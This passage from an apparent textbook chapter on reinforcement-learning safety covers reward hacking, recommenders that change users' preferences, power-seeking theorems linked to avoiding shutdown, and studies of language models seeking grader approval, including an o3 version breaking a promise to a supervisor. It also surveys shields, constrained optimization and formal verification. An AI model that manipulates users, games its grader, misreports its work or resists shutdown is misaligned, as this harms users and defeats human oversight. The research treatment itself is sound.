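When people's reactions supply the reward, an agent can increase it by changing the people. Suppose a viewer rates news at 3 per video and conspiracy videos at −5, but would rate conspiracy videos at 5 after watching one. Real people change more slowly. With γ = 0.9, showing news forever is worth 30, while showing conspiracy videos forever is worth −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40. A recommender that maximizes only the next rating shows news, but one that plans ahead shows conspiracy videos because they raise the viewer's later ratings. Similarly, the optimal model in performative prediction exaggerated its forecast because doing so made people easier to predict.

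A developer can't rule this out by setting γ to zero. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike gave agents a choice between a higher reward now and a higher reward on the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should always take the first. But some agents learned to take the second when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones. The comparison between learners covers many steps, so it favors those whose earlier actions raised their later rewards, even though no single learner is optimizing for them.

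In a simulated news service, population-based training also produced recommenders that changed their users more. Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so each learner rarely benefited from the changes it had caused. The same risk would arise with MONA if developers trained several versions and kept whichever earned the most reward over a long run.

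It is also hard to say what the recommender should have done. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat a person's preferences as part of the state, so the agent's actions can alter them. In the example above, each conspiracy video is worth 5 by the viewer's later preferences and −5 by the original ones. If the agent is rewarded according to the viewer's current preferences, it has an incentive to change them. If it is always rewarded according to the original ones, it may oppose changes that people welcome, such as a student coming to enjoy a difficult subject. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or made the agent too cautious to be useful.

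Language models can learn to manipulate only the people who are susceptible. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A spot check of 100 conversations would have about a 13% chance of including none of those users.

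### Keeping options open

Each exploit described so far depends on a particular flaw in the reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) study what optimal policies have in common across many rewards.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to one room, where the agent must stay. The right branch leads to a hall where it can choose any of three other rooms. If someone assigns four different rewards to the four rooms at random, the best room is on the right in three cases out of four. An agent that cares enough about the long run therefore usually goes right, whatever the rewards are for. Being switched off is like the room on the left, because it leaves the agent with a single future.

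The theorem makes this precise without assuming that rewards are random. It applies to all the versions of any reward function that can be made by shuffling its values among the states. If one action leads to all the long-run options that another does (up to a relabelling of the states) and some more, at least as many of these versions favor the first action as favor the second. The result is strongest when γ is close to 1. So an agent may have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nothing in its reward concerns being switched off.

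There are two serious objections to applying this theorem to real systems. First, designers don't choose a reward by shuffling, and they can reward an agent for letting itself be switched off. Second, the theorem describes optimal policies, and trained policies may not be optimal. If a robot never covers its camera during training, it never receives the reward for doing so, and training can't reinforce that action. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many decision rules that aren't optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular training process behaves like one of these rules.

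Experiments on simpler exploits have had mixed results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models in four games with hidden loopholes, one of which let them tamper with the reward, and the models often learned to exploit the loopholes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a general habit of cheating was harder to produce than expected. Reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems, built with 26 types of exploit, rarely produced one, possibly because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. OpenAI's gpt-oss models carried it over much more readily in tests with supervised training.

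### Do language models learn to seek reward?

The boat in CoastRunners repeated actions that had scored well, without reasoning about the reward. A language model may take into account that a program called a grader will score its work, and may reason about what the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. Reward seeking means working out what would be rewarded and acting on it. A model that could cheat on a programming task, but doesn't because it predicts that the grader would detect the cheating, is seeking reward without hacking it.

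Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists unintended actions that current models routinely take to score well, including writing the expected test results into a program and playing down problems with their work. Reward seeking is harder to detect in a model that takes no such actions, because the model does what its developers want as long as the grader rewards that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure reward seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader:

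1. Write fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents, about 20 million tokens in all.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

If the first copy does something 70% of the time when the grader prefers it, and the second does it 30% of the time when the grader opposes it, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The researchers didn't just describe the grader in the prompt, because the model might treat the description as false or as a sign of a test. They included a second authority because models that learned one authority's preference tended to generalize it to the others.

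To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points in favor of the grader, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports that a model based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed far less.

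They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the job without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With those beliefs reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

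The later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style, where the grader might prefer double quotation marks and users single ones. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more obedient in general. But the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored one authority. The results concern versions of o3 without safety training, not the model that OpenAI released.

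As the camera example suggests, a model that is honest because it expects the grader to reward honesty may stop being honest when it doesn't expect to be graded. Tests can't easily reveal this, since the model may expect a grader during a test. Further training may not remove the tendency either, if the model learns only what the grader rewards in one more kind of situation.

One explanation for the trend is that pleasing the grader works in every environment, while most other shortcuts work in only one. Suppose a model's habitual shortcut in each environment starts with a weight of 100, reasoning about the grader starts with a weight of 1, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever works. After ten rounds in one environment, the shortcut still has 100 times the weight of reasoning about the grader. After one round in each of ten environments, each shortcut has a weight of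 200, but reasoning about the grader has a weight of 1,024.

*Physics of RL* develops a mathematical model of this kind, in which enough variety in training can make up for a very low initial tendency to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. This is awkward for developers, who often try to fix a model that has learned the wrong goal by training it on a wider range of situations.

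Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and the Apollo framework, thinks reward seeking is common among current models. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the o3 study didn't find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in their training data, their size and the amount and variety of their reinforcement learning, comparing them can't show which difference matters. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model several times and vary one of these factors at a time.

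## Which safety guarantees are available, and what do they assume?

Even with an exact model and unlimited computing power, an agent may choose a policy that regularly causes accidents. The can-collecting robot would do so if a better battery raised the chance that a search on a low battery ends safely from 0.6 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged, including the discount factor of 0.9 and the reward of −3 for a rescue.

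A search on a low battery now has an average immediate reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The Bellman equations for a robot that always searches are:

v(high) = 2 + 0.72 v(high) + 0.18 v(low)

v(low) = 1.5 + 0.09 v(high) + 0.81 v(low)

The solution is v(high) = 17.57 and v(low) = 16.22. If the robot recharged once on a low battery and then went back to always searching, the value would be 0.9 × 17.57 = 15.81, and waiting once would give 15.59. Both are below v(low), so always searching is optimal, even though one in ten low-battery searches drains the battery. The robot spends two-thirds of its steps on a low battery, so someone has to rescue it about every 15 steps, whereas the best policy with the worse battery never needed a rescue.

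The designer could raise the penalty for a rescue, but only a penalty above about 4.27 changes the best policy. The designer could instead forbid searching on a low battery. This lowers the discounted value of starting with a high battery from 17.57 to 16.95, or about 3.5%, but the long-run average reward stays at 1.67 per step. Discounting favors the riskier policy because recharging gives up reward now for more reward later.

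### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, keeps harm separate from reward. The designer defines a cost for each kind of harm and sets a limit on its expected discounted total. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limits.

Starting from a high battery, a robot that always searches has an expected discounted number of flat batteries of 0.49. If the limit is 0.1, the best policy on a low battery is to search 45% of the time and recharge otherwise. This policy has a value of 17.08, and the robot runs flat about every 88 steps. A penalty can't reliably produce this compromise. On a low battery, the robot always searches if the penalty per flat battery is below 4.27 and always recharges if it is above 4.27. At exactly 4.27, every mixture of the two is equally good. A constraint can therefore make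 random choice necessary even though the robot sees the full state. If the designer wants no flat batteries, the limit has to be zero.

Linear programming solves small constrained MDPs exactly when the model is known. For neural networks, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a method that improves the policy in small steps. At each step it gathers runs under the current policy and estimates how a change would affect reward and cost. It then makes the best change that keeps the estimated cost within the limit d. The new policy has to stay close to the old one, because otherwise the old policy's data would say little about it. The expected cost of the new policy is then at most

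d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the upper limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one.

This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the discounted total cost to exceed the limit by 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, that total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow, so Achiam and colleagues chose larger steps. In experiments, their method enforced its constraints on simulated walking and running robots, but the bound doesn't imply this result.

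### Rare disasters and average costs

A limit on expected cost can also allow rare disasters. Suppose one policy causes $10 of damage on every run, and another causes $100,000 of damage on one run in 10,000 and none on the rest. Both have an expected cost of $10, so any limit that allows the first policy also allows the second.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that the total cost C of a run exceeds a level ℓ. Counting the runs that exceed ℓ gives a poor estimate when such runs are rare. If the true probability is 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing none. Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. Cantelli's inequality says that, if μ is below ℓ,

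P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

If the cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the probability that it exceeds a level of 25 is at most 10%, whatever its distribution. If the cost were normally distributed, the true probability would be only about 0.1%, so the method may reject policies that are safe enough. To guarantee a probability of at most 1% with the same mean and level, the standard deviation would have to fall to 1.5.

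Canary was the only method tested that reliably met its limit in all three simulated environments. Its theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it only bounds how far one update can overshoot, with the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)² as before, and doesn't account for errors in the estimates. Those errors matter most for disasters that haven't happened yet. A batch of 1,000 runs under the second policy above has a 90% chance of containing no damage. The estimated mean and standard deviation would then be zero, and so would the risk calculated from them.

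### Shields

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that isn't known to keep the system within a safe set of states. Finding that set requires looking ahead, because a state can be harmless in itself and still lead unavoidably to an accident.

Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff. Its state consists of the number of free cells ahead and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. On each step, the car can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it, and then it moves that many cells. The safe set can be found in three steps:

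1. Start with every state in which the car is still on the road.
2. Remove each state from which every action leads over the edge or to a state already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells | 4 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
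| 2 | Removed in round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Safe | Safe |

The first round removes the states from which the car goes over the edge on its next move even if it brakes. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking there leaves the car at speed 2 with no free cells, a state the first round removed. The third round removes nothing, so the remaining states are the safe set.

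Now suppose the car has four free cells and a speed of 2. Speeding up would leave it on the road with one free cell and a speed of 3. A one-step check would allow this, but the car could no longer stop in time. The shield blocks the move because the table marks the resulting state as removed. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) calls such states "irrecoverable" and gives the example of a drone that flies straight towards a tree until it is too late to turn.

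*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for learning agents. It treats the environment as an opponent that may do anything its description allows. In the paper's main example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds at the highest inflow would add 6 litres. Computing this shield required solving a game with 602 states.

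The shield needs a model of what is dangerous, but the model can be rough. For the tank, it contains only the limits on the flow rates. It includes no probabilities and nothing about energy use, and the agent learns about energy use for itself. The guarantee holds from the first step of learning, however the agent learns. The shield blocks only the actions it has to, given the model. If it replaces unsafe actions after the agent has chosen them, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

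The proof covers only behavior that is possible in the model, so if the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the tank may overflow even when the shield works as designed.

### Better choices among safe actions

A basic shield prevents accidents but may keep the agent from finishing its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles in its path. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves by stopping, it stood still forever. Their predictive shield simulates the next few steps, including its own future interventions, and uses the results to choose among the safe actions. When the shield simulated one extra step ahead, the agent found a way round the obstacles that was on average about 6% longer than the shortest route.

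They tested this on grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 cells. Looking ahead is harder when obstacles move. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that has to keep the agent out of all those cells leaves it little room to move.

Other shields allow some risk. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability that an action leads to an accident if the agent takes the safest available actions from then on. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action is above the threshold, the shield allows only the safest one. In Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, the threshold was 7.5%, so the shield blocked a move with an 8% risk.

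The threshold applies to each action, not to the whole run. The shield would allow ten steps in a row that each carried an immediate 7.5% risk of an accident, as long as the agent could avoid all further risk after each one. The chance of an accident over the ten steps would be 54%.

Rieder and colleagues also make shields easier to inspect by summarizing them with short decision trees. A shield is normally a large table of states and allowed actions, which people can't easily check for mistakes. The first tree shows how dangerous a situation is, and a second shows which actions are allowed and why. For a car on a three-lane highway, the table had 232,216 entries, while the first tree had 57 nodes and the second had 45 on average. Computing the shield took 50 seconds on a laptop. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the trees help people understand the shield.

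### Barrier functions and reachability

In the cliff example, a formula can replace the table. Let d be the number of free cells and v the speed, and define

B = d − v(v − 1)/2

The second term is the distance the car needs to stop, so B is its remaining margin. The car is in the safe set exactly when B is zero or more. A function like this is a control barrier function if every state with B ≥ 0 has at least one action that leads to a state with

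B(next state) ≥ αB(present state)

where α is a chosen number from 0 up to but not including 1. Braking keeps B unchanged in this example, so such an action always exists. An agent that takes only actions satisfying the condition never leaves the safe set, however long it runs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, calls this property forward invariance.

A larger α makes the filter intervene earlier. Suppose the car has ten free cells and a speed of 2, so B is 9. Braking leaves B at 9, keeping the same speed reduces it to 7, and speeding up reduces it to 4. With α = 0, the car may do any of these. With α = 0.5, the next B must be at least 4.5, so the car can't speed up. With α = 0.8, it must be at least 7.2, so the car has to brake.

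A valid formula is rarely this easy to guess. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis instead calculates the safe set by working backwards from the failures, as in the table, but for continuous motion and allowing for disturbances such as wind. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. At a million cells per second, one sweep would take 12 days with six variables and over 300 years with eight. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) puts the usual limit at fewer than six variables, while a drone's position, orientation and their rates of change make twelve.

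One way to reduce the computation is to calculate safety only for a limited time. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes the set of states from which the system can avoid failure until a chosen horizon, but the system may still fail afterwards. Another way is to use a predictive safety filter, which allows an action only if it can find a backup plan that leads from the resulting state to a small region already known to be safe. For example, a drone might always keep a plan for coming to a hover. This avoids calculating the whole safe set, but the filter has to find a new plan quickly enough at every step.

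These methods normally require accurate dynamics. Kang applies the same idea to a system whose dynamics are partly learned. A learned model is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, so Kang treats those situations as the danger to avoid. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, and let f(s, a) be the next state. The Lyapunov density model G satisfies

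G(s, a) = max { −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) }

Along any path, −log P is largest at the least familiar point. G is that largest value for the best path still available. If a familiar action has a density of 0.5, but every path after it passes through a point with a density of 0.01 or less, the action counts as having a density of at most 0.01, so an agent with a cutoff of 0.05 can't take it.

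In tests on a simulated hopping robot, too low a cutoff let the robot enter unfamiliar situations and fall over, and too high a cutoff made it stand still. Errors in learning G also weaken the guarantee. Even a perfect G only keeps the agent near its data, which is safe if the data came from safe behavior.

### When the policy keeps changing

A shield protects an agent whatever its policy is, but the shield has to run all the time. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, instead guarantee safety by limiting the policy's weights. They start with a policy that is safe on its original task and calculate a range for each weight, such that no combination of weights within the ranges makes the policy choose an unsafe action on that task. The agent then learns a new task, and whenever an update moves a weight out of its range, the method resets it to the nearest end of the range.

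The method certifies these ranges by checking the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If three of four actions are safe and their total is above 75%, at least one safe action has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less, so the policy's most probable action must be safe.

The researchers tested this by moving the holes in a 4-by-4 Frozen Lake. After ordinary training on the new map, 10% of the agents were still safe on the old one. A standard method for preventing forgetting, which penalizes changes to important weights, raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. All three methods reached the highest possible reward on the new map. On 8-by-8 maps, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on the new task.

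The proof has four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and someone has labelled every action that could lead straight to an unsafe state.
- Every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one.
- The original policy is safe by a sufficient margin.
- The agent always takes its most probable action.

The guarantee also covers only the original task, so the agent could still fall into a hole on the new map, during or after training.

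### Assurance cases

When engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they can write an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing procedure for supervised learning to reinforcement learning. The procedure has six stages, from defining the safety requirements to checking the finished system in use. One team trains the agent, and another verifies it with tests that the first team hasn't seen.

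Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It should have at least a 60% chance of reaching its goal before running out of energy, spend no more than 20 steps in hazardous zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of trips.

| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in hazardous zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team, 1,000 trips | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random trips | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
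| Verification team, 250 trips starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in random tests but failed two of them when it started near the obstacle. The verifiers also built a simplified Markov model from 5,000 trips and checked it formally. The model met all three requirements, so without the targeted test, the team might have approved the vehicle.

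Even the good results show less than they seem to. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 60.2% success rate over 1,000 trips shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 56.3%. An average of 15.9 steps per trip in hazardous zones doesn't show that every trip stays within 20. An assurance case makes such gaps easier to find by stating which evidence supports which requirement, but someone still has to look for them.

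### How the methods compare

| Method | What it promises | For how long | Main assumptions | Scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | Expected cost near a limit | Each update | Small policy changes, accurate cost estimates | Simulated robots, neural networks with thousands of weights |
| Canary | A bound on how far an update can overshoot a limit on risk | Each update | Bounded costs, accurate estimates of mean and variance | Three simulated environments |
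| Shield | No violation of a stated rule | Indefinitely | The model includes everything the environment can do | A tank, with 602 game states |
| Shield with a risk threshold | No action above the threshold if a safer one exists | A chosen horizon or indefinitely | Correct transition probabilities | A simulated highway, with 232,216 table entries |
| Barrier function or reachability analysis | The system stays in a safe set | Indefinitely, or up to a horizon | Known dynamics and limits on disturbances | Usually fewer than six variables for exact reachability |
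| SafeAdapt | No unsafe action on the original task | Every later update | Finitely many states, all unsafe actions labelled | Grids up to 8 by 8 |
| Assurance case | A reasoned argument that requirements are met | Until the system or its use changes | The tests represent real use | One simulated vehicle |

The strongest guarantees in the table come from the methods that need the most knowledge of the environment. Mentor-based methods need less of it because they rely on a person who already has that knowledge. Statistical bounds from logged data instead need records that cover the new policy's actions.

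### When the agent can't see the danger

Most of these methods also assume that the agent knows what state it is in. Suppose the can-collecting robot must never search on a low battery, can recharge at any time, and has a battery gauge that is right 90% of the time. After any search the battery may be low, and the robot can't rule that out from the gauge, so it has to recharge before every new search. It then averages 1 can per step, no more than it would get by always waiting. With a perfect gauge, it would average 1.67.

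If the designer accepts a small risk instead, the problem can become undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve it correctly in every case. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for some basic questions about partially observable MDPs, including whether a policy exists that avoids a set of bad states forever with a probability above a given threshold. The agent could hold infinitely many different beliefs about its state, and an algorithm that keeps finding policies just below the threshold can't always tell whether a better one exists.

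The theorem has limits that matter in practice. It applies only to runs with no fixed end, because with a fixed number of steps an algorithm can in principle check every possible plan. It also doesn't apply if the agent must avoid the bad states with certainty, because the exact probabilities then make no difference. The algorithm only has to track the set of states the agent could be in, and a problem with 20 states has about a million such sets. Finally, an algorithm may find a safe policy for a particular robot even though no algorithm can do so for all robots.

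### The debate over Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods from valves and vehicles to AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts, a specification, a world model and a verifier, which closely match those of a shield. For the water tank, the specification is the set of rules about the level and the valve, the world model is the range of flow rates, and the verifier is the program that solves the game. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

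One objection to guarantees that rely on a model of the world is that nobody can write down an accurate one. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about AI in the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of its behavior over short periods. He thinks the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model and whose starting conditions nobody could measure well enough.

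Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this. The world model doesn't have to be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification. It can also be a range of models, or deliberately allow for more than could really happen. For example, the tank's shield is correct for any inflow between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open, so nobody has to predict the actual flow.

This answer is convincing when physical limits are known and narrow, as they are for a pipe. It is weaker when the range of possibilities grows quickly, as with the moving obstacle that could be in 25 cells after three steps. A model wide enough to include everything people might do in response to an AI system could leave the system with almost no permitted actions. The specification can also be hard to write. "The tank must not overflow" is easy to state mathematically, but there is no agreed mathematical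 definition of harm to a person. The evidence so far supports guarantees for narrow systems with well-understood surroundings, but no one has yet demonstrated one for a general-purpose agent acting among people.

### Do cheaper proofs help?

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs was itself a major obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, working with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs that feed inputs to the libraries exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

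These proofs also rely on a world model, which describes a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Engineers designed both and wrote down how they are supposed to work, but no such specification exists for a patient's response to insulin.

If proofs were easy to produce, they would still help with sequential decisions. They could show that a shield's code has no bugs, or that a proposed barrier function satisfies its condition in every state of the model. Developers could also repeat a proof after each update, which they can't do with road testing because it takes too long.

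Developers could also use more cautious models. The shield for the car near the cliff assumes that the brakes always work. With three free cells and a speed of 3, the table lists the car as safe. If the road is wet and the first attempt to brake fails, the car goes over the edge, although the proof contains no error. A developer could prove safety for a model in which braking may fail once, and the car would then need six free cells instead of three. But the developer has to think of wet roads first and know that the brakes won't fail twice.

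Proofs can't supply that knowledge. A computer can check every step of a proof, but checking a model requires observations of the world. The probability of an accident is at most

P(accident while the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail)

Suppose a proof limits the chance of a failure while its assumptions hold to one in a billion per trip, but the assumptions fail on one trip in 10,000. The best bound for the whole system is then about one in 10,000, and a better proof would hardly improve it. Lowering the bound requires observing how often the assumptions fail. By the rule of three, bounding that rate at one in a million would take about three million trips without such a failure.

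## Does the framework fit language-model agents?

A language model produces text, and developers turn it into an agent by running some of that text as commands that edit files, query databases or send email. The framework of states, actions and rewards applies to such an agent, but what the framework implies for safety depends on what counts as one action.

### A reply, a token or a tool call

Answering prompts is a contextual bandit problem if each whole reply counts as one action and the next prompt comes from someone who never saw that reply. The state is the user's prompt, and the reward is a score for the reply. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way in 2022. People compared replies, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and the language model learned to write replies that this network scored highly. A developer can test such a system much like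 an X-ray program, by drawing 10,000 prompts from real use and counting the bad replies. In a conversation, however, the prompts aren't independent, because each one depends on the previous reply.

The action can also be a single token, which is a word or part of a word. The state is then the text so far, and each action adds a token to the end. The dynamics are known exactly, and the state has the Markov property because the model has no other record of the past. A reply of 500 tokens becomes a run of 500 steps, but this changes less than it seems to. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

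ln π(reply | prompt) = Σₜ ln π(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, REINFORCE makes the same update whether it treats a 500-token reply as one action or as 500 actions. The choice matters only if the developer adds rewards or value estimates partway through the reply. A token also can't do lasting harm while the reply is still a draft, since the developer can discard it.

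For an agent with tools, the natural action is a tool call, such as running a command or sending a message. The environment then includes files, accounts and people. After each call, the agent sees only a short text, such as "3 files deleted". Most of the state is not in that text, so the problem is a POMDP. For example, if a colleague changes a file after the agent has read it, the agent's context still contains the old version.

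| Action | State | What the action changes | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | The prompt | Nothing that affects the next prompt | Yes, until someone reads it |
| Token | The text so far | The text | Yes, until someone reads or runs it |
| Tool call | The text, plus files, accounts and people | Any of these | Only if the environment allows it |

The text can also lose information it once held. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software around it often replaces earlier parts with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, describes research showing that these summaries can silently drop safety rules from the start of the task. The summary keeps what the task needs, so it can omit a rule such as "never email customers", which makes no difference until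 the agent is about to email one. A summary that has lost such a rule is an approximate state that lacks the Markov property.

### Training over many turns

In single-turn training, the developer supplies every prompt, so a bad reply doesn't affect the next prompt. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the agent works through a whole task, with perhaps 100 tool calls, and receives a reward at the end, for example if its program passes a set of tests. Its earlier calls affect what it sees later in the task. It therefore practises in the situations its mistakes produce, as in DAgger, but learns from a reward instead of an expert's corrections.

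A single reward at the end gives little information about a long run. The GRPO algorithm runs the same task several times and reinforces the runs that scored above the group's average. If all the runs get the same score, the agent learns nothing. Suppose each tool call succeeds with probability 0.95 and one failed call ruins the run. With 20 calls, 36% of runs succeed, and 97% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. With 100 calls, only 0.6% of runs succeed, and about 95% of groups contain no successes.

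Chen and colleagues find the same difficulty throughout the research they survey, and report that developers respond by scoring intermediate steps as well as results. This makes it easier to assign credit, but it also risks rewarding agents for the steps instead of the result. Chen and colleagues also hypothesize that if researchers use similar ideas of good progress to train and test agents, the tests could miss a mistake in those ideas, though they cite no case where this has happened.

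Mistakes also have different consequences in multi-turn training than in actual use. Developers usually run the training in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer that they reset after each run. If the agent deletes a file that the tests don't need, its reward is unchanged and the reset restores the file. This training lets the agent practice recovering from failed commands, but it doesn't train it to avoid damage that the reward doesn't measure.

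### Errors that make more errors likely

The formula p to the power T assumes that an agent is equally accurate on every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for language models, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it got one word from the list, looked up its number, and added that number to a running total.

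All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy started near 100% and fell as the task went on, though a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever total it had before, so the decline wasn't caused by old errors carrying over into the total.

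Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but also got worse when it contained errors.

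Self-conditioning makes sense for a model trained to predict text. An ordinary document with several wrong sums is more likely to contain another, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to further errors. This becomes a problem when an agent uses its predictions as actions, because its past errors then make it more likely to err again.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes errors on 1% of turns while its history is clean and on 10% of turns after its first error. Over 100 turns, it makes 4.3 errors on average, compared with one if the first error had no effect on later turns. As with behavior cloning, a test that used a clean history for every turn would measure only the 1% error rate and miss the difference.

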